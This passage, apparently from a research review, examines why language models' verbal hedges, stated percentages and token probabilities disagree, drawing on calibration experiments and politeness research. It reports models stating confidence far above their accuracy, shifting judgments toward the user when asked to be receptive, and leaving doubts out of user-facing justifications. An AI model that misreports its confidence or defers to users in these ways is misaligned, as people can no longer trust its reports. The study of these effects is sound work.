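| Average over the 20 pairs | Bare context | "Answer:" context | "Guess:" context |
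|---|---|---|---|
| Token score | 0.149 | 0.185 | 0.732 |
| ECE of the token score | 0.309 | 0.297 | 0.308 |
| AUROC of the token score | 0.568 | 0.549 | 0.757 |

The stated probability is the same throughout, with an ECE of 0.433 and an AUROC of 0.702. In the bare context it separates right answers from wrong ones much better than the token score does, but in the "Guess:" context it does worse. The token score's AUROC rose in all 20 pairs. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so stretching or shrinking the scale could not have raised it. The context must have changed which answers the model appeared surest of.

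The average ECE is almost the same in the bare and "Guess:" contexts, even though the token scores are very different. The score was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 pairs in the bare context and above accuracy in all 20 in the "Guess:" context. For a model that is right 30% of the time, a typical bare score of 0.15 is 15 points too low, and a typical "Guess:" score of 0.73 is 43 points too high. For a model that is right 65% of the time, the errors are 50 and 8 points. The bare context is therefore better calibrated for the weaker model and the "Guess:" context for the stronger one, and these differences cancel in the average.

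The researchers therefore looked at each pair separately. In the bare context, the ECEs of the stated probability and the token score differed by 0.304 on average, regardless of which was better. Moving to the "Guess:" context changed that difference by 0.287 on average, almost as much as the difference itself. In 8 of the 20 pairs, the change clearly reversed which signal was better calibrated.

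The choice of scoring context can change whether a researcher infers trained hedging. Suppose a model tells a user that the capital of Australia "may be Canberra". A researcher who scores "Canberra" in the bare context might get 0.15 and conclude that the hedge was justified, while one who uses the "Guess:" context might get 0.73 and suspect trained caution. In the experiment, these were the average scores for the same answers in the two contexts, and the models had not hedged at all.

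The average score rose from 0.149 to 0.732 partly because the software always took the most likely token, so each answer was one that the model favored in the "Guess:" context. To measure this effect, the researchers collected another set of answers under an instruction that asked only for a short guess. Both sets received nearly the same average score in the bare context, but in the "Guess:" context the original answers scored 0.732 and the new ones 0.545. Even the new answers scored far higher in the "Guess:" context than in the bare one. They were also easier to separate into right and wrong there, with an AUROC of 0.730 against 0.573 in the bare context.

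Earlier researchers chose different contexts, which may explain some of their disagreements over whether stated numbers or probabilities are more reliable. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* reviews twelve such studies, which used fifteen methods. Of the eleven methods whose context is explicit, six took the probability-based signal from a prompt that did not ask for confidence, and five from one that did.

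### Which words in the prompt matter

The bare and "Guess:" contexts differ in several ways, so the researchers also varied the user's message and the opening of the reply separately. They paired each of four versions of the message with each of the two openings and measured the token score's AUROC for all eight combinations.

| User's message | Reply opens with "Answer:" | Reply opens with "Guess:" |
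|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.549 | 0.611 |
| Request for a short guess and nothing else | 0.722 | 0.719 |
| Original prompt without the request for a probability | 0.742 | 0.759 |
| Original prompt | 0.709 | 0.757 |

Most of the improvement comes from telling the model to give a short guess and nothing else. Asking for a probability leaves the AUROC almost unchanged when the reply opens with "Guess:" and lowers it when the reply opens with "Answer:". These results therefore provide no evidence that asking for confidence makes the model examine its belief more carefully.

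More likely, the instruction rules out full-sentence openings, which can make "Canberra" an unlikely first word, so the remaining variation depends more on the model's uncertainty about which city is right. The multiple-choice results fit this explanation. Even the bare prompt for those questions asked for just a letter, and changing the context moved the ECE difference by only 0.071 on average. Without Qwen3.5-9B, which accounted for most of that change, the average was 0.027.

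The gap between a prose hedge and a token probability depends partly on how much freedom the prompt gives the model. A conversational question lets the model choose its opening, tone and length, while a scoring prompt usually removes that freedom. A researcher who takes prose from a conversation and probabilities from a scoring prompt has therefore changed the instruction as well as the format.

### Spaces, letters and the marking of answers

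Moving "Answer:" from the user's message to the reply also changes the first token of the answer. The answer starts without a space in the bare context and follows one in the "Answer:" context. The AUROC of the token score fell only from 0.568 to 0.549, and the ECE difference changed by 0.031 on average. The boundary between the user's message and the reply also moved, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of the space, and the two changes could partly offset each other. Together, they had far less effect than the instruction. In the experiment described earlier, a space changed the ranking of models, so the effect can sometimes be larger.

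Switching between the geometric mean and the probability of the first token alone changed the ECE difference by 0.054 in the bare context and 0.060 in the "Guess:" context. Changing how ECE was computed had an even smaller effect, averaging 0.027 or less.

Changing the rule for marking answers affected the bare context much more than the "Guess:" context. By default, *Same Answer, Different Confidence* counts an answer as correct if it contains the reference answer or the reference contains it. A stricter rule requires an exact match, ignoring capitals and punctuation. On the three collections where the strict rule was usable, it lowered accuracy from 49% to 39%. This changed the ECE difference by 0.181 in the bare context but by only 0.005 in the "Guess:" context. Stated probabilities were above accuracy, while token scores in the bare context were mostly below it, so lower accuracy made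 the stated probabilities look worse and the token scores look better. In the "Guess:" context, both signals were already too high, so both looked worse by about the same amount.

*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* describes a scoring error in its own software. When prompts asked five models to reason step by step about school science questions, the models' measured accuracy fell from 71–90% to 10–20%. The software had counted an answer as correct only if the reply, or its last line, began with the right letter, but most replies began with a word of reasoning. Rescoring the same replies with a more lenient rule gave accuracies of 47–71%. Under the strict rule, a model that stated 70% confidence would have looked grossly overconfident even if that confidence was well founded.

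The same audit compared two common ways to read a letter's probability: using it as is, or dividing it by the total probability of all valid letters. Over 125 combinations of model, test and prompt, the choice changed ECE by 0.149 on average. In the most extreme case, Mistral-7B judging the sentiment of short sentences, ECE was 0.891 with the undivided probability and 0.066 with the divided one. The average somewhat overstates the effect, because the audit used one rule to identify the model's answer and another to decide whether it was correct. With a single rule for both, the average change was 0.114, and in half the combinations it was 0.017 or less. The choice usually makes little difference, but for a few prompts it determines whether the model appears badly or well calibrated.

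Readout error can therefore be large enough to produce the gap by itself. It can also make a hedge look better supported than it is, because a low undivided letter probability may mean only that the model was about to write "Let's think" instead of a letter.

### Letters, samples, numbers and requested hedges

The experiments described so far compare stated numbers with probabilities and leave out prose. Terranova and colleagues included hedges in their tests, which used 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages. They prompted each model separately for a letter alone, a letter with a percentage, and a letter with a hedge. As described earlier, letter probabilities were the best calibrated and stated numbers the worst.

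In this comparison, changing the prompt can also change the model's answer, and so its accuracy, whereas *Same Answer, Different Confidence* holds the answer fixed. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, moving the instruction away from the text to be classified lowered accuracy for all five models, by 6 to 47 percentage points, on two tests with short inputs. When the formats produce different answers, some of the difference in calibration may come from the answers themselves.

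Hedges also have to be converted into numbers, which can add another readout error. Terranova and colleagues collected readers' interpretations of 560 hedged answers and scored each new hedge by the most similar ones in that collection. The scores differed from the readers' mean by an average of 7.5 percentage points. For about 11% of the expressions, though, the readers' own ranges split into groups that did not overlap. Japanese readers, for instance, were divided on whether a double hedge meant almost no confidence or low confidence. Italian and Hindi speakers read more confidence into weak expressions than most of the others did, and Japanese speakers read less into strong ones. A model could therefore use equally strong wording in two languages and appear more cautious in one of them.

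Some of the models' verbal reports corresponded to less than 25% confidence on questions with four options, although the most likely of four options must have a probability of at least 25%. One explanation is that the models were using a different scale, on which zero means "I am guessing" rather than "this is certainly wrong". People often do this. Someone who picks one of four cities at random may say they have no confidence in the answer, even though it has a 25% chance of being right. Another explanation is that the models were using familiar phrases and numbers out of habit, as their preference for multiples of five suggests, without working out what probabilities these implied. In either case, a report can be too low to be a coherent probability without any training aimed at caution.

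When Terranova and colleagues removed the options, they compared only hedges and token probabilities, using five post-trained models with 8 to 12 billion parameters and 500 questions per language. The hedges then had the lower ECE, but neither signal identified errors well, with an AUROC of 0.564 for hedges and 0.554 for token probabilities. The change in ranking can't be attributed to the missing options alone, because the token score was now an average over the words of an answer instead of the probability of one letter, and another language model judged whether the answers were correct.

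In the free answers, at least 0.24 of the hedges' ECE of 0.49 came from overconfidence rather than excess caution. Accuracy in the hedged format was 25%, and confidence cannot go below zero, so underconfidence can contribute at most 0.25. The prompt requested these hedges, so the results don't measure how often the same models would hedge unprompted.

### Stated numbers that are far too high

Stated numbers did worst in that comparison, and *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* illustrates how bad they can be. It tested five post-trained models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro, a hard test with ten options per question. After each answer, the researchers asked for a probability between 0 and 1.

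| Model | Accuracy | Stated number minus accuracy | Stated number minus letter probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 16% | 78 points | 25 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23% | 60 points | 60 points |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 26% | 67 points | 34 points |
| Mistral-7B | 28% | 71 points | 49 points |
| Phi-4-mini | 29% | 61 points | 47 points |

The last column compares each model's stated number with its letter probability on the same questions. In every case the stated number was higher, and the letter probability was closer to the truth. If one of these models had hedged in prose, the hedge would have contradicted its stated number and been more accurate.

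The models were still overconfident when the researchers repeated the test with a question that asked for a percentage. The amount by which confidence exceeded accuracy changed by less than 10 points for four of the five models. For Llama-3.2-3B it fell from 60 to 32 points, but that figure comes from a single version of the prompt, because too many replies to the other versions contained no readable number.

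Missing confidence scores are a separate problem. When Mistral-7B classified sentences under one wording of the task, it gave a readable confidence in only 0.2% of cases, compared with at least 94% under three other wordings. An average over the readable replies could therefore cover nearly all of a model's answers or almost none, depending on the wording.

The overconfidence also depends on the task. On four easier tests, stated numbers were sometimes better calibrated than letter probabilities and sometimes worse. A gap in which the stated number is too high is therefore most likely on hard questions, where a sincere model should also hedge most. Such a gap is weaker evidence of trained hedging because it is common even when the hedge is right.

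### Changing the template

If stated confidence reflects a settled belief, a model that is surer of one answer than another should be surer of that answer in any reasonable format. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested this with five models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They used 500 questions from each of six sets covering factual recall and mathematics, giving 15,000 replies per format. In one format, the model stated its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. In another, it chose one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea". In the last, it could answer or pass, and it scored one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and zero for a pass.

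The researchers set in advance a minimum rank correlation of 0.60 between formats. A rank correlation is 1 when two formats put the questions in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. They found correlations of 0.126 between numbers and labels, 0.247 between labels and the decision to answer, and −0.069 between numbers and the decision to answer.

The correlations with the numbers were bound to be weak because 13,121 of the 15,000 numbers were 90 or higher, which left little variation to rank. The choices to answer or pass show a contradiction that does not depend on ranking. For a model with confidence p, the expected score from answering is p − 2(1 − p), or 3p − 2, which is positive whenever p is above two thirds. A model that is 90% sure should therefore always answer, yet 26.8% of the replies with a stated confidence of 90 or higher had a pass in the other format. In those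 cases, the stated number did not reflect the model's confidence, the model misinterpreted the scoring, or it had no stable confidence to report. None of the three formats left room for politeness or a cautious prose style.

Ghosh and colleagues also show how a scoring cutoff can create the appearance of excessive hedging. They adjusted stated confidence and sampling agreement to fit the accuracy on separate questions, then sorted 831 questions by whether each measure was above or below 0.5. In 90 cases stated confidence was low and sampling agreement was high, which they labeled excessive hedging. The opposite occurred only 9 times. But in eight of the nine combinations of model and question set, adjusted stated confidence never went above 0.5, so it could never count as high. Without the cutoff, stated confidence was on average only 0.006 lower than sampling agreement, and the apparent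 bias toward caution disappeared.

The same study is a warning against relying on ECE. On 842 questions for which all the signals were available, adjusted stated confidence had an ECE of 0.037, about half that of sampling agreement, at 0.070. But it was worse on the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. That score has three parts:

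Brier score = calibration error − resolution + accuracy × (1 − accuracy).

Here the calibration error is squared, and resolution measures how much accuracy varies between answers with different confidence. With an accuracy of 28%, the last term is 0.202 for both signals. Stated confidence gives about 0.002 − 0.032 + 0.202 = 0.172, and sampling agreement gives about 0.008 − 0.064 + 0.202 = 0.146. The stated labels were well calibrated because they stayed close to average accuracy, but this also limited their resolution to half that of sampling agreement.

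Xia and colleagues seem to have reached the opposite conclusion about stability. They tested eleven models, including GPT-4o and one with 123 billion parameters, and reworded the instruction in ten ways, for example from "answer the question" to "provide an answer to the question". Across wordings that led to equivalent answers, the standard deviation of stated confidence was only 0.01 to 0.02 on the two collections that the main results cover.

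The two findings are compatible. Xia and colleagues changed a few words and kept the type of report the same, whereas Ghosh and colleagues replaced a number with a label or a decision. A model that habitually writes 95% would be very stable in the first test but contradict itself in the second. Xia and colleagues also found that stated confidence hardly changed when the meaning of the answer did. Its sensitivity was 0.03 on one collection and 0.07 on the other, where 0 means that the score ignores the difference between answers. The probability of the whole answer was slightly less stable across wordings but more sensitive to meaning, at 0.17 and 0.20.

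*Same Answer, Different Confidence* also tested what affects the stated number by putting a chosen answer after "Guess:" and letting the model write only the probability. A correct answer received only 5.6 points more than a plausible wrong one that another model had given to the same question, and in 46% of the pairs both received the same number. Spelling had a larger effect on one collection of trivia questions with several accepted forms of each answer, where the standard form received 11.4 points more than the first alternative on the list. When the researchers supplied that alternative form of the correct answer, it received slightly less confidence than the wrong answer.

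When a model had got a question wrong, it also rated its own answer 4.4 points higher than another model's wrong answer, although the prompt did not say who had written either. This may only be consistency, since a model that finds an answer likely enough to write should also rate it fairly highly. The stated confidence does contain some information, since answers to entirely different questions received only 18% on average. But it barely differs between a correct answer and a wrong answer of the same kind, such as Canberra and Sydney for the capital of Australia.

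### Base models and larger models

Almost all of these results come from post-trained models, so they cannot show what a model was like before post-training. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* repeated its main test on the base versions of its five models. Moving from the bare to the "Guess:" context changed the ECE difference by 0.140 on average, about half as much as in the post-trained models. The token score's AUROC rose in 9 of 20 pairs, compared with all 20 in the post-trained models.

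Post-training may teach a model to follow the instruction, so that the instruction affects the probabilities more. The evidence for this is weak, because base models often ignored the requested format. The researchers could use 93% and 97% of the replies from the two Qwen base models, but only 37%, 16% and 12% from the other three. The usable replies may come from unusually easy questions or from ones that suited the format. The other three models also have no chat template, so their prompts had a different structure.

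Ghosh and colleagues had a similar problem. They had planned to compare a 7-billion-parameter base model with its post-trained version, but the base model used essentially two of the five labels, "certain" and "no idea". The rules they had set in advance excluded a signal with so little variation, so they could not make the comparison.

The effect of scoring context is less likely than the other results to be limited to small models. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* found it in four larger post-trained models, with 14 to 72 billion parameters, where the ECE difference changed by 0.306 to 0.359. The very high stated numbers on MMLU-Pro come from models with at most 8 billion parameters, and the contradictions between numbers and decisions come from one family of small models. The strongest current models may well do better on both.

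Even in the small models, these experiments do not rule out post-training as a cause of the gap. Post-training could have taught a model to write 95% after almost any answer. If the model also hedges in prose because it is unsure, the formats disagree because post-training distorted the number, and the hedge is the better guide to the model's uncertainty.

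## Experiments that change the social situation

Someone who is sure that a friend has made a mistake may still say, "I think you may be wrong," to spare the friend's feelings. If language models have the same habit, some of the gap between the confidence they express in prose and in numbers is a legitimate format effect. Researchers can test this by keeping the facts fixed and changing the listener, the stakes or the tone of the request.

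### Hedging as politeness

Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's politeness theory (1978) starts from the idea of face, the public self-image that people want to protect. Positive face is the wish to be liked and approved of, which criticism threatens. Negative face is the wish to be free from impositions, which a demand for a favor threatens. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) summarizes the options of a speaker who has to threaten someone's face. The speaker can be blunt, show approval of the listener (positive politeness), play down the imposition (negative politeness) or hint. The choice depends heavily on who has more power, how socially distant the two people are and how much the speaker is asking for. Hedging is a form of negative politeness, so the theory predicts more of it toward a boss than toward a friend.

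A hedge can also protect the speaker. *A direct and comprehensive test of two postulates of politeness theory* (Sirota and Juanchich, 2015) describes a physician who thinks that a patient is likely to develop cancer. She might call it "possible" to soften the news, or "quite possible" to avoid blame if the patient stays healthy. Fear of blame can also make a speaker sound more certain, as when a physician who worries about missing a cancer says "very likely."

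### How listeners read "probably" and "possibly"

In *Communicating Likelihood and Managing Face*, Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2005) used listeners' interpretations to study whether people can call something probable when they know it to be certain. They gave 112 business students eight statements that someone had supposedly made to them, all containing "possibly" or all containing "probably." Four statements were neutral, such as a forecast of a snowstorm in Scotland, and four were criticisms or impositions, such as "You have probably made a big mistake." For each statement, the students rated how well ten probabilities, from 10% to 100%, fitted what the speaker might have in mind.

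The best-fitting probability for "probably" averaged 0.67 in neutral statements and 0.80 in unpleasant ones. For "possibly" it rose from 0.58 to 0.70. The students inferred more certainty from the same word when it softened something unwelcome, but they still took it to express some doubt. Contrary to Bonnefon and Villejoubert's prediction, the ratings did not keep rising all the way to 100%.

Besides politeness, the statements also differed in how much the speaker was likely to know. People generally know more about a friend's mistake than about next week's weather, so the students may have assumed the speaker was better informed about the mistake.

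*Tactful or Doubtful?*, published the following year, avoided this problem by using two medical conditions that were about equally common in France. Bonnefon and Villejoubert asked 810 adults to imagine their family doctor telling them that they would "possibly" suffer from insomnia soon, and to imagine the same about deafness. After rating the probabilities, the participants said whether the doctor had used the word out of uncertainty or tact. The share who chose tact was 17.4% for insomnia and 60% for deafness.

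| Best-fitting probability for "possibly" | Insomnia | Deafness |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who chose uncertainty | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Participants who chose tact | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| All participants | 0.59 | 0.67 |

Severity made little difference among people who interpreted the word in the same way. The average was higher for deafness because more people thought the doctor was being tactful. If only 17.4% had thought so, the average for deafness would have been about 0.58 (0.174 × 0.74 + 0.826 × 0.55), almost the same as for insomnia. However, participants chose their own interpretations after rating the probabilities. Someone who expected deafness for another reason could have decided afterward that the doctor was being tactful.

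These results matter for methods, such as that of Terranova and colleagues, that score the confidence in a model's hedges using readers' ratings of similar answers. If the ratings come from neutral answers, the method may score the same phrase too low in an unwelcome answer, where a reader who recognized the hedge as tact would infer more confidence. Part of the apparent gap between formats would then be a measurement error.

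### What speakers do with a 50% chance

Listeners may expect tact that speakers don't practice, so Sirota and Juanchich tested speakers directly. They described two situations to 132 Americans. In one, a friend has bought a used car without a warranty, and in the other, a friend has invested all his savings in stocks. In each, the participant believes there is a 50% chance that the car will break down or the stocks will lose value, and the friend asks about it. Participants chose one of seven phrases as their answer, from "a very small probability" to "quite probable," with "evenly probable" in the middle, and then chose a reason for it.

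Participants attributed 110 of the 264 choices, or about 42%, to tact or caution, and 136 to communicating the probability they had in mind. They gave other reasons for the remaining 18. The table combines the two situations.

| Reason for the choice | Phrase below 50% | "Evenly probable" | Phrase above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communicating the probability (136) | 10% | 56% | 35% |
| Tact (69) | 39% | 29% | 32% |
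| Caution (41) | 44% | 20% | 37% |

Speakers who said they were being tactful or cautious chose different words from speakers who said they wanted to inform. Participants later used a slider to show what percentage each phrase meant to them. When Sirota and Juanchich replaced each chosen phrase with that person's own percentage, informative speakers averaged 57.3%, tactful speakers 6.8 points less and cautious speakers 11.6 points less. These percentages only translate the speakers' words. Nobody had the chance to give the friend a percentage, so we can't tell from the study whether the numbers speakers chose to tell a friend would also have differed.

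Tactful speakers therefore averaged 50.5%, closer to the true 50% than the informative speakers' average. They chose the accurate phrase less often, but their errors in the two directions nearly canceled. Polite wording can differ from plain wording without being less accurate on average.

Because participants gave their reasons after choosing a phrase, some may have been justifying a choice they had made for another reason. *Do people really say it is "likely" when they believe it is only "possible"?* (Juanchich and Sirota, 2013) had already reported three experiments in which people were told which goal to pursue. Speakers told to be polite gave a lower chance of a burglary than speakers told to be informative, but a higher chance of finding a good cheap car. People told to be polite may do what they think the experimenter wants, a problem the later study avoided. The two designs have different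 weaknesses, but people changed their wording in both.

However, tact can explain a gap that appears only in prose only if it changes words and leaves numbers alone. The available evidence on numbers comes from listeners, and it suggests that tact affects numbers too. Sirota and Juanchich (2012), in *To what extent do politeness expectations shape risk perception?*, ran four experiments on how people interpret numerical probabilities. Listeners who thought a speaker was being polite or cautious judged a bad outcome to be more likely than the speaker had said, even when the speaker had given a number. They evidently thought that "there is a 30% chance your stocks will fall" could be a tactful understatement.

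Politeness affects a percentage given in conversation, but it may not affect one written for a program, because there is no listener to protect. If politeness causes the gap in a language model's confidence between answer formats, the gap should shrink when the model tells a user the percentage in conversation and grow when it writes the percentage for a program. Researchers can test this by comparing the two kinds of percentage, without knowing anything about the model's training.

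### Language models in assigned roles

Ulmer and colleagues put language models in similar social situations. They gave 250 trivia questions to six commercial models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. In a neutral condition, the model's role was to answer trivia accurately. In eight others, it played one side of a relationship, such as an employee answering a boss, a citizen answering a monarch, a suspect answering an interrogator or a parent answering a child. The researchers told the model to answer in a short, natural sentence and either give a percentage, use hedges or other verbal markers, or express no confidence.

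In the neutral condition, most models expressed confidence in either words or numbers, or not at all. In strict hierarchies, they almost always expressed confidence, and often used both formats although the instructions told them to pick one. The questions were the same, so the social setting changed how the models reported confidence.

More verbal markers don't necessarily mean more doubt, though, because the list includes strengtheners as well as hedges. The strengtheners include "certainly," "must," and "Of course!", so some of the markers may be courtly language that a citizen would use with a monarch.

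Calibration changed with the role as well. For numbers, Ulmer and colleagues used ECE. For words, they used Yule's Y, which measures whether strengtheners go with right answers and hedges with wrong ones. Let a be the number of hedged wrong answers, b strengthened wrong answers, c hedged right answers and d strengthened right answers. Then

Y = (√(ad) − √(bc)) / (√(ad) + √(bc)).

If a model hedges 16 wrong answers and 16 right ones, and strengthens 4 wrong answers and 36 right ones, then √(ad) is 24, √(bc) is 8 and Y is 0.5. A value of 0 means the choice between hedging and strengthening is unrelated to correctness, and a negative value means the model tends to hedge wrong answers less often than right ones.

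Both measures varied greatly between roles. Across their tests of roles and subject areas, the researchers found ECEs of up to 44% and values of Y from perfect use to reversed use. If a role made a model more cautious everywhere, multiplying the odds of a hedge over a strengthener by the same factor for right and wrong answers, Y would stay the same. The role must therefore have changed which answers received hedges, unless accuracy changed or the counts were too small to be reliable. Small counts are a concern because a single hedge can produce a perfect score. For example, a model that hedges one wrong answer and no right ones gets a Y of 1 even if it strengthens twenty wrong answers, as long as it also strengthens at least one right one.

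The changes in numerical calibration count against the simplest politeness explanation, in which the listener affects the words but not the numbers. But the roles changed the speaker's motives as well as the listener. The employee wants to impress the boss, the suspect wants to avoid suspicion, and the scientist wants to appear rigorous. A model could respond to these motives by changing its percentages as well as its wording, and the experiment can't separate the effects of motive and status.

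*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) also found that Llama-3-70B, GPT-4o and Claude 3 gave higher confidence estimates for expert personas and lower ones for laypeople, although accuracy stayed about the same. The models may have been estimating how well such a person would do, so a researcher who puts a persona in the prompt should not assume that the stated number reflects the model's own confidence.

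### Demanding a straight answer

*Demands Are All You Need* tested three tones of request but did not specify the listener. Posted on the forum LessWrong in February 2026, it collected 900 responses from GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, half to factual questions and half to opinion questions. The demanding version of each question ended, "I need a straight answer. No maybes, no qualifiers, just tell me."

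| Average hedging score (0 to 4) | Caveats invited | Nothing added | Straight answer demanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions of opinion | 2.38 | 1.59 | 0.43 |
| Factual questions | 0.81 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

The drop from 2.38 to 0.43 overstates how much a demand reduces the models' ordinary hedging, because the higher score comes from prompts that asked for caveats. Compared with the plain question, the demand lowered the score by 1.16 points, and asking for caveats raised it by 0.79. Asking for caveats also produced hedges on factual questions that had almost none when asked plainly. All three models scored 3 on how many continents there are, though some hedging is reasonable there because the answer depends on how one divides the land.

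The study has several limits. Each model answered each version only once, so the result for any single question could be due to chance. The averages for opinion questions cover 150 responses each, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the overall drop. GPT-4o mini scored every response, including its own. A person who checked 100 of the scores agreed exactly on 67 and came within one point on 92. Larger models may respond differently.

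*Demands Are All You Need* doesn't measure accuracy, so it can't show whether the lost hedges were useful, and the demand may have made some answers worse. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes research in English, Chinese and Japanese in which impolite prompts tended to lower models' performance. A blunt prompt could therefore make answers more likely to be wrong while also removing their hedges.

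Because the demand forbids qualifiers, a fairer test of tone would compare an abrupt request with a polite one, neither of which mentions hedging. The present design shows that a user can control how much the model hedges, which is compatible with the hedging being either an empty habit or a sincere warning.

### Stakes and framing

Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, tested whether five recent models become more careful when the consequences are serious, as people do. They chose questions in health, psychology and economics that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time, and wrote documents supporting a wrong answer to each. The model then had to use the document in a task with low stakes, such as writing text for a personal blog, or high stakes, such as writing text for an official leaflet that readers would trust. A careful model should refuse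 more often when the stakes are high, or point out more often that the document conflicts with its own answer.

GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-27B followed this pattern most consistently, but none of the five models followed it in every comparison. Claude Sonnet 5 refused high-stakes tasks more often than the others, while GPT-5.4 more often did the task and corrected the error. A study that counted only hedges would miss both reactions, because models can respond to stakes by changing what they do while showing little or no extra caution in their wording.

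In a simpler multiple-choice test, Luo and colleagues compared each model's reasoning with the short justification it wrote for the user. Gemini and two open-weight models mentioned the conflict more often in their reasoning than in their justifications, while Claude mentioned it far more often in its justifications. Reluctance to contradict a user's document could explain why a model leaves its doubts out of the justification, but not why Claude's justifications contained more of them. Politeness toward the user is therefore unlikely to explain the gaps in all five models.

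Hedging can also change when the listener and the stakes stay the same. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 240 high-stakes scenarios, presenting equal probabilities as gains or losses, much as an operation can be said to have a 90% survival rate or a 10% death rate. The category of advice changed with the framing in 32.4% of matched prompt groups. Most changes involved uncertainty, and few were direct reversals, such as from "do it" to "don't."

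A change in hedging after a change in wording is not enough to show that the hedge was polite. Describing an outcome as a loss may call for more tact because it sounds like worse news, but Zhang and colleagues greatly reduced the effect of this wording by putting the probabilities into a standard form. This suggests that much of the effect came from how the models processed the numbers.

### Feedback from a speaker with a known opinion

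Most of these experiments leave some doubt about what the model believes. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (Zhao and Hawkins, 2025) avoids this doubt by including the speaker's opinion in the prompt. In a typical scenario, Bob asks John how his presentation went, and the prompt gives John's true opinion on a scale from zero to three hearts. The prompt may also specify whether John wants to be informative, kind or both. John knows what he thinks, so any softening in his reply must have a purpose other than expressing uncertainty.

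When the scenarios offered eight fixed replies, people and the larger models often made similar choices. After a terrible performance, for example, both preferred "It wasn't terrible" to "It was bad" if the speaker wanted to be both honest and kind. But when the speaker's only goal was to inform, models sometimes still chose softened replies, while people were more direct.

Zhao and Hawkins then asked 156 people and three models to write their own feedback. People used less negative politeness, which includes hedging and indirect phrasing, when they had a high opinion of the work. The models kept using it more than people did, even when giving praise. This is good evidence that models soften their wording without being unsure, although the measure covers more than hedges.

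Another group of 156 people compared the replies and preferred those written by models in 66% of trials. The mix of politeness strategies didn't differ significantly between the preferred and rejected replies, so this result doesn't show that people reward hedging. They may have chosen the models' replies for their fluency or warmth, and the hedging may have been incidental.

### Receptive wording and deference

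Hedging can also help people disagree. Psychologists call language that shows a willingness to engage with an opposing view "conversational receptiveness". It includes hedging one's own claims, acknowledging the other person's perspective, stressing points of agreement and phrasing things positively. It differs from deference, in which speakers change their judgment to suit the listener, because a speaker can hedge heavily and still tell someone plainly that they were in the wrong.

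Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, examined this difference with posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault in a conflict. They took comments that blamed the poster and had a language model rewrite them more receptively. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases, yet the rewrites scored much higher on common measures of social sycophancy, which count features such as validation and indirectness as signs of trying to please. Inferring insincerity from hedged wording could be the same mistake.

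A further experiment tested whether a model could become more receptive without becoming more deferential. Each model judged the same conflict twice, once as told by the user and once as a neutral third-person account. The deference score is the share of cases in which the model assigned the user more blame under the neutral account, plus half the share in which the blame was equal. A score of 0.5 means that the user's perspective made no difference on balance.

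| Deference score | Ordinary reply | Told to be receptive | Revised after judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

When the researchers told the models to be receptive, their judgments shifted in the user's favor. At 0.56, Claude went easier on the user who told the story more often than it did the opposite, by 12 percentage points. When the models judged first and revised their wording afterward, receptiveness still rose considerably but the judgments hardly changed.

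The revised replies show that wording can be softened without changing the judgment, as the politeness explanation requires. The replies to the direct instruction show that asking for softer wording can also change the judgment. Similarly, Terranova and colleagues found that asking for hedged wording changed the probabilities of the option letters. A researcher who asks for polite prose in one prompt and a number in another may therefore be comparing two different judgments.

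The test by Isley and colleagues measured how much fault a reply assigned, not confidence directly, so a model could become less sure of its verdict without changing the score. Hedging was also only one of several features that changed in the revised replies, and the researchers told the models to stay faithful to their original judgment. Hedges alone might behave differently in a conversation without that instruction.

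### Human text or post-training

A model that adjusts its hedges to the situation has learned something about when people hedge, and it had many chances to learn this in pretraining. Bonnefon and Villejoubert cite a count of 787 probability terms per 20,000 words from American English speakers. Of these terms, 39% served to manage face, which is about one polite probability term in every 65 words. A model that predicts such text well has to learn when these terms appear, even if nobody rewards it for being polite.

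The fixed-choice experiment by Zhao and Hawkins allows a more direct comparison because it included base models. The rank correlation with people's choices was 0.66 for the base Llama-3.1-70B and 0.73 for the instruction-tuned version. For Qwen2.5-72B, the figures were 0.65 and 0.66. Most of the match with people's choices was therefore present before post-training. These correlations cover choices among phrases such as "wasn't bad," so they don't show where a model's habit of writing "I am not certain" comes from.

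When the scenario gave the speaker no goal, post-training seems to have brought Llama-3.1-70B's default choices closer to plain speech, rather than simply making them more polite. The correlation between these choices and the model's choices when told to be informative rose from 0.58 in the base version to 0.75 in the tuned one. The correlation with its choices when told to be both informative and kind fell from 0.86 to 0.74.

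Post-training could still have taught or strengthened polite hedging in other models. In a preregistered experiment with 200 people, Isley and colleagues found that receptive versions of human comments scored 1.50 points higher for quality on a seven-point scale. If the raters in preference training have similar tastes, they will reward this style. Model-written comments, which were already more receptive, gained only 0.13 points. On those figures, raters would have much stronger reasons to reward a blunt model for becoming more tactful than to reward a tactful one for going further.

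Cultural differences don't settle the question either. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that leading models scored more than 40% below native speakers in situations that call for taarof, a Persian system of ritual politeness, and used Western directness instead. Pretraining on mostly English text would produce this result, and so would post-training with mostly English-speaking raters.

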